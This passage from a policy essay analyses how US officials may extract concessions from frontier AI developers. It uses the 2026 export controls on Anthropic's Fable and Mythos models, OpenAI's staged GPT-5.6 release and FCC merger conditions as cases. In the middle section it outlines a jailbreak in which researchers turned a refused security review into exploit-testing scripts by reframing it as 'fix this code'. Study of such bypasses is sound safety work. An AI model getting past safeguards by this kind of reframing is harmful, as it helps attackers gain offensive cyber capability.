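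Without a deadline, *D* has no upper limit. Executive Order 14409 caps the government's early access at 30 days, but the cap does not apply to a recall under another law. Officials may also lengthen a delay because they can trade its end for concessions. In *Does "Grease Money" Speed Up the Wheels of Commerce?*, Kaufmann and Wei (1999) examined the idea that bribes help business by speeding up a slow bureaucracy. They pointed out that this idea treats the slowness as fixed, whereas officials who profit from delay have a reason to create more of it. In AI review, *D* may therefore depend partly on how much developers are willing to concede.

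A right of appeal can lower both *q* and *D*, because an official is less likely to order a hold she expects to be overturned, and a successful appeal ends the hold early. A developer that cannot appeal must either wait or negotiate with the official who ordered the hold.

Calling a review "voluntary" does not set *q* to zero, because other parts of government also have power over developers. A developer might be free to decline a test and still expect trouble over an export licence, a government contract or a merger. Because *q* is each developer's own estimate, one use of such a power can raise it across the industry, as the June directive against Anthropic's models may have done. Even at a *q* of 0.05, the developer in the table would spend up to $25 million to stay on good terms with officials.

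American telecommunications regulation offers a small but clear example. In a 2004 speech, Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told the industry to respect four "Internet Freedoms", which the commission had not adopted as rules. The commission then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, recounts that the company made a "voluntary" payment of $15,000 and the commission closed the investigation. Madison River never admitted wrongdoing or conceded that the commission had any authority over the matter. But it did agree to a consent decree, so the pressure left a public record that critics could examine.

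### More than one gatekeeper

A developer may need the goodwill of several offices at once: the NSA, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the officials who administer export controls. Even if the developer satisfies one of them, the others are not obliged to agree.

Shleifer and Vishny argued that weak governments that do not control their agencies suffer very high levels of corruption. One reason is that independent gatekeepers ignore how their demands affect each other. If two offices must both agree to a release, each knows that asking for more makes the developer more likely to give up, but it considers only what it would lose itself, not what the other office would lose.

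Suppose that the value of a release to its developer is spread evenly between zero and $120 million, and that a developer abandons a release when the total demanded exceeds its value. A single office would collect the most by demanding $60 million, and half the releases would go ahead. Two offices acting separately would each demand $40 million, for a total of $80 million, and only a third of the releases would go ahead. Together, the two offices would also collect less than the single office.

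Olken and Barron tested this reasoning on Indonesian roads in *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (2009). Their surveyors rode with truck drivers on 304 trips and saw more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station attendants. Payments changed with the number of checkpoints in a way that suggested separate officials were each adding their own charge. The study also found signs of hold-up, in which an official exploits someone who has already invested too much to turn back. These results support the pricing logic, but they cannot show that American officials extract anything from AI developers, who have lawyers and access to the press.

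Putting one office in charge would stop separate demands from piling up, but a politician who wanted to misuse the review would then have only one office to control. If any one of several offices could clear a model, none could demand much in return, but developers would take their models to the least careful examiner.

### When informal pressure is justified

Lawyers often call informal official pressure jawboning, and most who write about it disapprove. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended it for industries that are changing quickly. A formal rule based on poor information may last for years after the facts have changed, and court challenges to it can leave everyone uncertain. If the agency does nothing, the public has no say during what may be the industry's formative period. Wu thought a threat could be better than either a formal rule or inaction, although he found informal methods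 much harder to justify in mature industries. He counted the FCC's handling of internet calls among the successes of the informal approach.

This argument applies well to frontier AI. An official who learns that a model can break into hospital systems should not have to spend a year writing a rule before asking the developer to fix it.

Brito replied that Wu had offered a false choice, since agencies can also investigate, hold workshops or use emergency procedures to make rules. He objected that threats give undue power to officials who aren't bound by any predictable procedure. He noted that three years after the speech, the FCC did open a formal inquiry into enforcing Powell's principles, and he took this as proof that the commission could have gathered facts without making threats. But an inquiry at that pace would outlast many generations of AI models. His objection is stronger against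 a government that keeps relying on private warnings after it has had time to write rules.

Wu's defence of threats also does not cover unrelated concessions, because it rests on the agency's uncertainty about a new technology or business practice. Uncertainty about whether a model can attack a power grid may justify an urgent request to delay its release, but not a request for a factory or an endorsement.

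### What weakens the official's position

Publicity is probably the easiest defence. A developer can publish the demand, and the official then has to explain to Congress and the press how it relates to safety. Sidak thought extraction works best when few people detect it, and suggested this as one reason politicians seem to collect so little relative to what they could threaten to take. But the developer may hesitate to go public because it will need the same official's cooperation at its next launch. Its lawyers and lobbyists may also hesitate to antagonise people they deal with for other clients. Sidak noticed this conflict of interest in Washington generally.

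Courts reduce the value of a threat even when nobody sues. Sidak argued that firms should discount a threat by the chance that a court would strike it down. If suing cost the developer in the first row of the table $10 million and halved *q*, refusing would cost $60 million instead of $100 million. Sidak's example was the pricing rules that the FCC issued after a 1996 telecommunications law. Local telephone companies persuaded an appeals court to suspend the rules and then to strike them down. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1999, but the suspension had protected the companies in the meantime. An AI developer would depend even more on a quick suspension, because winning after two years would do little for a model with a seven-week lead.

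Developers have some bargaining power because the government itself needs their models. A national security agency hoping to use a new model will not want another office to drive its developer away. This protection is limited, because officials can hold a model back from the public while their own agencies go on using it.

The small number of frontier developers both strengthens and weakens their position against the government. The government cannot easily replace a supplier that refuses to cooperate, and a handful of companies could agree to resist improper demands together. But they also compete, so each may fear that a rival will concede first and launch while it waits. A few companies with a lot to lose are also easier to threaten profitably than a large population. McChesney imagined a tax of one dollar on each of 285 million Americans and concluded that politicians could not profit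 by threatening it, because collecting even 25 cents from each person to buy them off would cost more than it raised. An official who wants something from the frontier AI industry needs to contact only about half a dozen companies.

McChesney expected little extraction from new industries because they have little capital to take. Sidak responded with the example of Microsoft and suggested that success in an innovative industry might itself attract extraction. Frontier AI fits Sidak's suggestion better, since its leading firms are young but have already invested very large sums.

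### Telling extraction from safety bargaining

The formula applies equally to honest regulation. A developer that fixes a dangerous flaw to avoid a hold is also comparing *c* with the cost of refusing, so its agreement proves only that the official had leverage. A large concession doesn't prove that the demand was improper either, because some safety measures are expensive.

Better evidence would come from what happened between the demand and the release. Suppose examiners find that a model writes working attack code, the developer adds a safeguard, and the examiners clear the model after a second test shows that the attacks now fail. That is ordinary safety bargaining, even if the first conversation was unpleasant. If they instead clear the model without a new test, a week after the developer has announced a factory in a politically important state, extraction becomes a much better explanation.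 Investigators would still need to rule out coincidence, for instance by finding messages that linked the factory to the clearance, or by showing that officials kept holding back a model with the same test results from a rival that had announced no factory.

It would also help to know how officials responded to alternatives. An official who cares about the risk should accept any fix that reduces it equally, including one that costs the developer less. If she rejects an equally effective safeguard and insists on her original demand, she probably wants the concession for its own sake. Records of who first proposed a condition would be useful too. A condition that technical staff wrote down before negotiations began is easier to defend than one a political aide added after the tests were finished.

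Even with all these records, some demands would remain ambiguous. For example, officials might request early access for a hospital group whose chairman is a large campaign donor. Investigators could ask whether officials used the same criteria to choose the other recipients, and whether the group used the model to find and repair flaws.

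## Has the US government already used such leverage on AI developers?

In June 2026 officials restricted new models from two American developers, first Anthropic and then OpenAI. Both companies changed their plans, so officials clearly had leverage. It is harder to establish what they used it for, partly because Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon dispute

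Anthropic's Claude was one of the few language models cleared for certain classified work, and removing it from the military's systems could take months, according to a February profile in Fortune (2026). *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders' alarm when they realised how much they relied on one company and that they might lose access to its model. Anthropic had set limits on the military's use of Claude, and the two sides could not agree about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

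On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The designation went further than a customer changing suppliers, because it also affected what other companies could sell to the Pentagon. Microsoft, for example, concluded that it could still offer Anthropic's products to all its customers except the Defense Department. In *An interview with Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the designation exceeded the government's powers under the statute. He expected it to have little effect on revenue but feared "some kind of wider chilling effect". The dispute went to court, and Anthropic kept its limits.

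None of this was pre-release review, but it gave some officials a grievance against Anthropic three months before the company released its next major model. Jain (2026) reports in *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was still calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 1 May.

### From release to shutdown in four days

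Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The US government and UK AISI had both helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A source at the company, cited in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump has cut off access to the world’s best AI model*, said officials had raised no national security concern at that stage.

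Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, then found a way around some of those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about this on 11 June. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that he brought it up on a scheduled call about another subject, but Cai and Haslett (2026), in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, cite a person who said Amazon was answering a request for feedback. Jassy also spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and, by Nolan's account, stressed that other developers' models worried him too.

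Senior officials met the next morning. A White House official told Politico that they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". Amodei then took three calls, in which he argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than one that would remove all of Fable's guardrails. The officials urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline, according to Nolan. The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. Quartz (2026) reported that Trump had personally authorised the restriction.

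The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model. Under American rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic shut the models down entirely because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

The Commerce Department's legal grounds were a 2018 law about emerging technologies and a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown lawyers in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The lawyers found some factual basis for the worry about military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do, but called a licence requirement covering every foreign person worldwide unprecedented. Commerce had also advised companies, in three opinions since 2009, that using cloud software remotely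 was not an export.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already public vulnerabilities, which other models could find without any bypass. It also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no specifics. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the letter warned of misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Both accounts can be true, because the department could have named a general danger without describing the flaw that had alarmed it.

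Anthropic gave a fuller account at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic had tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's paper, described its method in remarks quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The researchers took code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable to review it for security problems. When Fable refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned its answer into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris thought this should never have led to an export control. According to Techzine, more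 than a hundred security experts also protested the order because it took a tool away from defenders abroad while attackers could turn to open-source or Chinese models.

The administration's case doesn't depend on this one technique being dangerous. Fable had the hacking ability of Mythos, held back by safeguards, and outsiders got past one of those safeguards within days of the launch. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. An official who feared that the next bypass would be worse might reasonably have wanted the model withdrawn while specialists checked it. Even the blogger who ridiculed the evidence thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down when the government asked.

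David Sacks, a White House adviser, defended the order in those terms, writing on X that officials had asked Amodei to "fix the jailbreak or de-deploy" and that "Dario refused". Anthropic did not mention a refusal, though Politico's account of the calls suggests that Amodei did not agree to withdraw the model. A senior official told Lawrence (2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company's response had damaged the government's trust. CEPA, a think tank, reports both the White House's description of the order as "a last resort" and Anthropic's complaint that nobody had genuinely asked it to cooperate.

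Sacks's account leaves out how little time Anthropic had. The company later needed up to two and a half weeks to train and test a fix, so if the deadline was 90 minutes, withdrawing the model was the only way to meet it.

### What Anthropic did to get its models back

Talks began the day after the order. People familiar with them said in a June report carried by Fortune (2026) that officials told Anthropic the restrictions would end once it had dealt with their security concerns. The company had a lot to lose by holding out. It had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to go public, and rivals were free to win its customers.

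On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The less guarded model therefore returned first, to US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. That order makes sense if the aim was to help defenders before attackers had the same tool. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable again the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, more than a third of the median seven-week lead.

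By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had also published four promises to the government. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives Lutnick's shorter list. In exchange for the removal of the export controls, Anthropic would look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity.

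| What Anthropic changed or promised | On Lutnick's list? | Bearing on the stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier against Amazon's technique | Yes, in general terms | Direct, though other models could do the same work |
| Earlier government access to new models and their safeguards | Not explicitly | Strong for future models; covers national security generally, not only cyber |
| Quick reports of serious jailbreaks and misuse | Yes | Strong |
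| Staff teams and computing power for joint research | No | Depends on the research |
| Work on a common industry standard | Yes | Indirect; does not make Fable safer |

The classifier is the best evidence that this was ordinary safety bargaining. Officials objected to a bypass, Anthropic blocked it, and CAISI tested the new safeguards before the controls ended. The public knows CAISI's verdict only from Anthropic, which reported that the centre's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers did find the old safeguards that strong, the case for the original order looks weaker. The new classifier also wrongly blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

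The research promise is the loosest. Anthropic promised to set up teams for "shared government priorities" and to provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Testing a large model takes a lot of computing power, so examiners may need this allocation, but an agency could also use it for work unrelated to the safety of any model. Anthropic described its promises as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, so officials may not have demanded this one.

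Neither list includes any change to Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. If officials had required Anthropic to drop those limits before Fable could return, that would have been a clear example of an unrelated concession.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of government had tested and approved the model. An unnamed source said that officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

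Axios mentions no legal order behind the request. Executive Order 14409 gave officials no power to limit a release, and its framework did not yet exist. OpenAI still agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer.

OpenAI used milder words in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), saying that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. OpenAI accepted a limited launch as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". A developer makes that sort of choice when it expects refusal to harm it more than a short delay would, although OpenAI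 did not say what it thought would happen if it refused. OpenAI had also begun dealing with officials over the model before the order against Anthropic.

There was a security reason for caution. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had found bugs in Chromium and Firefox and some components of an attack, though it had not produced a complete working attack by itself. A limited launch gave testers time to look for weaknesses in the safeguards before the model reached millions of people. The choice of partners is harder to assess. Early access to a leading model is commercially valuable, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* noted that the criteria for approving customers were unclear.

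CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and the public launch followed on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quoted a White House official who denied this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official called the tests and meetings voluntary and said release decisions rested "entirely with the companies". That was probably correct as a matter of law, but OpenAI had limited its launch for 13 days because two White House offices asked it to.

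### Michael's warning

In October Michael made the threat more general. By then he was a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, responsible for the government's relationship with AI developers and for how they report incidents. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* summarised his interview as a vow to use export controls and other executive tools to check companies that "don't cooperate with the government".

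The word "cooperate" may be the outlet's rather than Michael's. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) gives more of the exchange. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, Michael said they were. He cited the June case as proof that the government would act, saying that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under controls within two hours. He promised urgency "should there ever be a real issue", which suggests he had emergencies in mind. But he did not define a real issue, and he listed Justice Department enforcement among the other tools.

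In the same interview he ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon, so the contract dispute was still unresolved four months after the controls ended. The same official was now dealing with the company both as an unwanted supplier and as a developer whose models the government might restrict.

### Security, retaliation or improvisation?

What officials did after 12 June supports the good-faith reading more than what they did that day. They let selected defenders use Mythos again, had CAISI test the new safeguards, and lifted the controls once Anthropic had blocked the bypass. They also asked OpenAI, with which they had no comparable quarrel, to restrict a model of similar ability. On 12 June, they consulted the NSA and asked for a voluntary withdrawal before they issued an order. But they left other models alone, although by Anthropic's tests those models could produce the same results,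 and this fits the good-faith reading badly. Officials could answer that Fable had more dangerous abilities behind its safeguards. That would justify fear of a later bypass, but it would hardly justify a 90-minute deadline for this one.

People who suspect retaliation can point to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Nolan reports that the contract fight had deepened animosity towards the company among Trump's technology officials, and Trump had once called it an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". The day after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted of having "kicked Anthropic out" of the Pentagon. The Hindustan Times article suggested that export controls had been a convenient way to target the company.

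Yet the complaint that started these events came from Amazon, an investor with no obvious wish to see Anthropic punished, though it also sells competing products. Politico does not list Hegseth or Michael among the officials on the calls. Quartz (2026) reported that about a week after the order, Trump no longer saw Anthropic as a threat and called Amodei "nice" and "smart". An administration seeking revenge would have had little reason to let the company back within three weeks. Hostility might still explain why officials gave Amodei so little time, or why they didn't believe his assurances. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security (quoted in thezvi, *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*). Less than a week later, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with.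 . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*).

Officials may simply have been improvising, which would explain most of what the other two readings do not. They had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak must be before a model should come down, and Anthropic began drafting one with other companies only afterwards. They used an export law that the government had apparently never applied to a model in this way, but two weeks later they made a request to OpenAI instead, with no published criteria. They also described the process differently. Lutnick wanted agencies to have "approved" a model, according to Axios, while the White House denied that approval existed.

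The most likely explanation on this evidence is that the alarm about security was sincere, but people who already distrusted Anthropic handled it without rules. They may still have been biased, since officials without criteria have more room to act on a grudge. The comparison with OpenAI doesn't settle whether they were, because OpenAI accepted limits before its launch, while Anthropic resisted after its own. The harsher treatment of Anthropic might reflect its resistance, its history with the Pentagon, or both.

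Better documents would help answer this question. Journalists and lawyers have seen the letter of 12 June, but the department has not published it. The NSA's assessment of Amazon's findings would show whether officials had grounds that Anthropic didn't know about. A record of the calls would show what officials demanded and whether anyone brought up the Pentagon contract.

### Pressure, concessions and unrelated concessions

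The US government has indisputably put pressure on AI developers. Its formal legal order of 12 June removed two models from the market. Its request to OpenAI was informal, but the company confirmed that it had limited its launch in response. Michael then told every developer, through an interview, that the government regarded its actions in June as a precedent.

Both companies also made concessions. Anthropic retrained a safeguard and promised more access, information and research support. OpenAI restricted its customers for nearly two weeks. Lutnick presented some of Anthropic's promises as part of an exchange, though it is not publicly known which side proposed them.

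The record does not prove any unrelated concession. The closest candidates are Anthropic's computing power, if agencies use it for something other than security research, and the selection of OpenAI's first customers, if officials favoured friends, but nobody has produced evidence of either. Michael opposed another obvious candidate, government ownership of AI companies. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that he answered "I hope not" when asked in September whether the government should own part of the big AI companies. His view matters somewhat because the same administration had taken a 10% stake in Intel and, in a separate case, a share of revenue in return for chip export licences.

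The companies' silence is only weak evidence that officials asked for nothing improper, because the talks were private and both companies will need the same officials at their next launch. Outsiders could at least check the research promise if Anthropic or the agencies published how much computing power the government has received and what it has used it for.

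## What do broadcast and merger approvals show about unrelated conditions?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American broadcasters and reviews many telecommunications mergers. For decades, companies have made promises to the FCC in return for approval. The FCC publishes its decisions, so outsiders can compare what a company promised with the harm its merger could have caused.

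### How a licence transfer becomes a negotiation

When a company that holds broadcast or wireless licences changes owners, the FCC must decide whether the transfer serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". It first checks that the deal complies with the law. It then considers what harm the deal might do, whether conditions or voluntary commitments would remedy that harm, and what benefits the deal would bring. If it can't conclude that the deal serves the public interest, it must order a hearing, which may continue past the merger agreement's expiry.

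The phrase "public interest" is open-ended, but the FCC has set itself some limits. It counts only benefits that are related to the transaction, verifiable and likely to reach consumers. It also holds that industry-wide problems belong in general rulemaking. If it always followed these principles, it would accept few unrelated concessions.

FCC Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth told Congress in 1999 that companies seeking a licence had to do things the agency "could not for lack of statutory authority require outright in a rulemaking" (quoted in Skorup and Koopman, 2016).

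These bargains rarely reach court. The company that made the promise usually has the best grounds to challenge it, but it wants the merger. To sue, it would have to argue that officials forced it to make its own written offer, and it would face the same officials at its next application. The Mercatus Center's *How FCC Transaction Reviews Threaten Rule of Law and the First Amendment* calls many of these concessions "practically unappealable" because they count as voluntary. Outsiders also struggle to challenge these deals. When the film company Skydance bought Paramount in 2025, the FCC ruled that none of the objectors had properly shown a right to petition against the deal, though it considered their arguments informally.

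### Cheap broadband and NBC

Comcast, the largest American cable operator and internet provider, wanted control of NBCUniversal, which owned the NBC network and many cable channels. In *Applications of Comcast Corporation, General Electric Company and NBC Universal, Inc* (2011), the FCC worried that Comcast would charge rival distributors more for NBC's programmes and hinder online video services that might replace cable. Many of its conditions for approving the deal addressed those dangers directly. For example, Comcast had to keep selling standalone broadband at a reasonable price, so that customers could watch online video without buying cable television.

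Comcast also promised internet access for less than $10 a month to about 2.5 million low-income households. This concession was unrelated because it would not stop Comcast from overcharging a rival for NBC's programmes, although it did go to poor households rather than to anyone in government. The FCC listed it among the merger's benefits, separately from the remedies for harm. Next TV's *Comcast to Offer $9.95 Broadband to Low-Income Households* reported that Comcast made the pledge the day before the FCC announced it was approving the deal, subject to conditions and a vote.

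### The promises of 2025

Frontier ran telephone and broadband networks in 25 states. Verizon's purchase of the company threatened to remove a competitor at nearly two million locations that could get both Frontier's wired broadband and Verizon's wireless home service. In *Frontier Communications Parent, Inc. and Verizon Communications, Inc. Application for Consent to Transfer Control* (2025), FCC staff found that about 97% of those locations had at least one other fast provider, and concluded that the merger was unlikely to do material harm.

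The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, was also concerned about Verizon's diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. Insurance Journal's *FCC Approves Verizon Deal to Acquire Frontier After DEI Changes* (2025) reports that he announced an investigation of Verizon in February. On 15 May Verizon wrote to him that it was ending the programmes, and the FCC approved its merger with Frontier the next day. The FCC said that the commitment would strengthen Verizon's "investment and service quality efforts", but did not explain how. It also expected the changes to prevent discrimination. Nothing in the order suggests that buying Frontier would have made Verizon more likely to discriminate, though preventing discrimination may be a proper aim for a government.

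Verizon also needed approval from California, which had its own rules on diversity. In testimony to the California Public Utilities Commission, Verizon had to argue that its promises to Carr were consistent with those rules. The commission eventually approved the deal with its own enforceable conditions, so both regulators obtained commitments from Verizon.

Skydance's purchase of Paramount, which owned the CBS network, threatened competition less because Skydance owned no television stations. Objectors feared job cuts, higher fees for distributors and influence from Tencent, a Chinese company with a small stake in Skydance. In *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), the FCC found no material harm.

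Skydance nevertheless promised on 22 July that the new company's programming would reflect viewpoints from across the political spectrum and that CBS's reporting would be "fair, unbiased, and fact-based". It also promised to have an ombudsman review complaints of bias for at least two years and report to the company's president, and confirmed that it would end Paramount's diversity programmes. The FCC approved the deal two days later by two votes to one (Fortune, 2025).

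Six months earlier, Skydance and Paramount had told the FCC that viewpoint conditions would amount to an attack on the First Amendment. They were responding to the Center for American Rights, a law firm that had complained about CBS's news coverage and asked for such conditions. The firm then suggested several, including an ombudsman. The companies may have changed their minds on the merits, but the merger was also behind schedule. Paramount had expected to complete it in the first half of the year (CBS News, 2025).

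The FCC refused many other conditions in the same two orders.

| Merger | Proposed condition | Who wanted it | FCC's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon–Frontier | Binding promises on service quality | A trade union | Refused: matter for other proceedings |
| Verizon–Frontier | Modern network connections with other carriers by a deadline | Smaller carriers and their associations | Refused: industry-wide issue |
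| Verizon–Frontier | Checks on emergency calls before retiring old circuits | A 911 services company | Refused: problem predated the merger |
| Verizon–Frontier | End diversity programmes | Offered by Verizon after Carr opened an investigation | Accepted as "firm and definite" |
| Skydance–Paramount | Minimum staffing at stations | Trade unions | Refused: no evidence of a link to the merger |
| Skydance–Paramount | Minimum amount of union-made programming | Trade unions | Refused: barred by the First Amendment and the Communications Act |
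| Skydance–Paramount | Varied viewpoints and an ombudsman | Center for American Rights; then offered by Skydance | Accepted as a benefit |
| Skydance–Paramount | End diversity programmes | Center for American Rights; then offered by Skydance | Accepted as "firm and definite" |

The FCC therefore applied its relatedness test to unions and competitors but not to promises that suited its chairman. It could reply that it refused to impose conditions on unwilling companies and only accepted what willing ones offered. In a footnote, it called its approval of the Paramount deal "not conditional". But it also made its conclusion "subject to the commitments", so it is unclear what would happen if Skydance broke one.

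TheWrap quotes Carr's argument that the promises in the Paramount approval would enable CBS to operate in the public interest. The FCC also cited the Comcast merger, in which it had found an ombudsman effective against editorial bias at NBC. That precedent weakens the claim in Public Knowledge's *FCC Formally Approves Paramount Global/Skydance Media Merger in Deal Likely To Harm* that the conditions were unprecedented. However, the FCC had discussed harm to journalistic independence as a potential result of the Comcast merger in 2011, while in 2025 it found no such harm for the ombudsman to remedy.

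A lawsuit settlement was more troubling. Before the approval, Paramount agreed to pay $16 million towards President Trump's library to settle his lawsuit over CBS's editing of an interview with Kamala Harris. In her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025) accused the FCC of using its power to pressure Paramount into settling. The FCC's majority called the lawsuit unrelated to its review. If officials did make approval depend on the payment, that would be a much clearer case of political capture than the broadband plan, because the money went to the president's own project. The timing is consistent with such a condition but does not prove there was one.

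### The family viewing hour

Officials can also press a broadcaster when no merger is pending. In 1974 congressional committees were urging the FCC to do something about sex and violence on television. Its chairman, Richard Wiley, met the heads of the three networks and pressed them to act themselves, but did not propose a rule. In 1975 the broadcasters' trade association added the "family viewing hour" to its code, which kept programmes unsuitable for families out of the first hour of network prime time and the hour before it. Broadcasters had to renew their licences every three years, so they had reason to take a chairman's suggestions seriously.

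Writers and producers sued, and in *Writers Guild of America, West v. FCC* (1976) a federal judge in Los Angeles held that Wiley's pressure had violated the First Amendment. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 1979 because the FCC should have considered the complaint first. In 1983, eight years after the policy began, the FCC ruled on its own conduct and decided that its former chairman had not acted improperly, and the writers still had no lasting court ruling in their favour.

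Some FCC chairmen have declined to use this kind of influence. In 2004 Michael Powell refused to stop the broadcaster Sinclair from showing a film critical of John Kerry, then a presidential candidate. The Mercatus Center notes that Powell cited agency precedent and the First Amendment. Wiley's FCC was subject to the same amendment, so the difference probably depended a good deal on who was chairman.

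### Are unrelated conditions ever worth having?

The lawyer Bryan Tramont described the practice as an abuse long before the 2025 cases. In *Too Much Power, Too Little Restraint* (2000), he argued that the FCC's leaders used licensees' vulnerability and weak legal oversight to pursue their own policies. He complained that they imposed many requirements they could not or would not enforce, and that separate obligations for each company made regulation less transparent and predictable.

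His point about enforcement fits some cases better than others. The FCC's order made Comcast's commitments enforceable, and in 2012 the agency's enforcement staff negotiated a consent decree with the company that drew on that order. Skydance's promise of unbiased news would be much harder to enforce. Officials would have to judge whether reporting was fair, which would give them a reason to keep watching the newsroom.

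Defenders point to what these bargains have achieved. Jordan's *FCC Merger Conditions* summarises a 2013 study, written with G. Shaffer, that compared the promises the FCC obtained from merging companies with its failed attempts to reach similar goals through rulemaking. Comcast, for example, accepted policies on online video, digital inclusion and community journalism that the industry had strongly opposed as general rules. Jordan acknowledges the critics' worries about secrecy and pressure on companies but concludes that the conditions often benefit the public.

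The broadband plan gives this defence some support. An earlier industry proposal for half-price broadband had depended on government money and, according to Next TV's *Cable Commits To Sweeping Broadband Adoption Program*, "never got off the ground". Comcast's plan did start, and Comcast reported that it had connected more than 41,000 homes by December 2011. That was under 2% of the 2.5 million households in the original promise, though the programme was new and Comcast later relaxed its entry requirements. An FCC fact sheet records that other companies also announced cheap offers that year, after the FCC's chairman challenged the industry to help. The merger may have set an example for them, but if companies with no merger pending would join voluntarily, the FCC may not have needed the merger to get cheap broadband.

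A larger problem is that officials of any party can use this defence. Carr could say that Congress would never have required CBS to appoint an ombudsman, just as his predecessors could say that it would not have required cheap broadband. Randolph May, who has criticised these bargains since 2000, sympathised with the aims behind the Skydance conditions but opposed them in the Free State Foundation's *What Goes Around Comes Around* (2025). He thought Democratic commissions had extracted unrelated concessions much more often, and that critics of the Skydance deal rarely admitted it. May wants Congress to allow only conditions narrowly tailored to a harm specific to the merger, a rule that would have blocked both the ombudsman and the cheap broadband.

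### How far the comparison reaches

AI developers face some of the same pressures as merging companies. "National security", the ground for the June 2026 order against Anthropic, is about as open-ended as "public interest". Delay hurts companies in both settings, probably more in AI. The FCC took more than ten months to decide the Paramount case, more than six times as long as the median model stays in the lead.

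Comparing AI model review to FCC approvals somewhat exaggerates officials' leverage over AI developers. The FCC can withhold consent to a licence transfer, but Executive Order 14409 doesn't let officials block a model, so they would have to rely on another law or informal pressure. The order's cyber remit is also narrower than the public interest standard that the FCC applies.

The FCC has a statute, several commissioners and published orders, all of which the American review of AI models lacks, but these did not prevent the unrelated conditions in the three mergers. The statute's main test was too vague to exclude them. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves $20 Billion Verizon–Frontier Merger* (2025) explains that the commissioners did not vote on the Verizon deal because staff approved it under delegated authority. Gomez called it a "backroom deal". She then pressed for a vote of the full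 commission on Paramount, which she got but lost.

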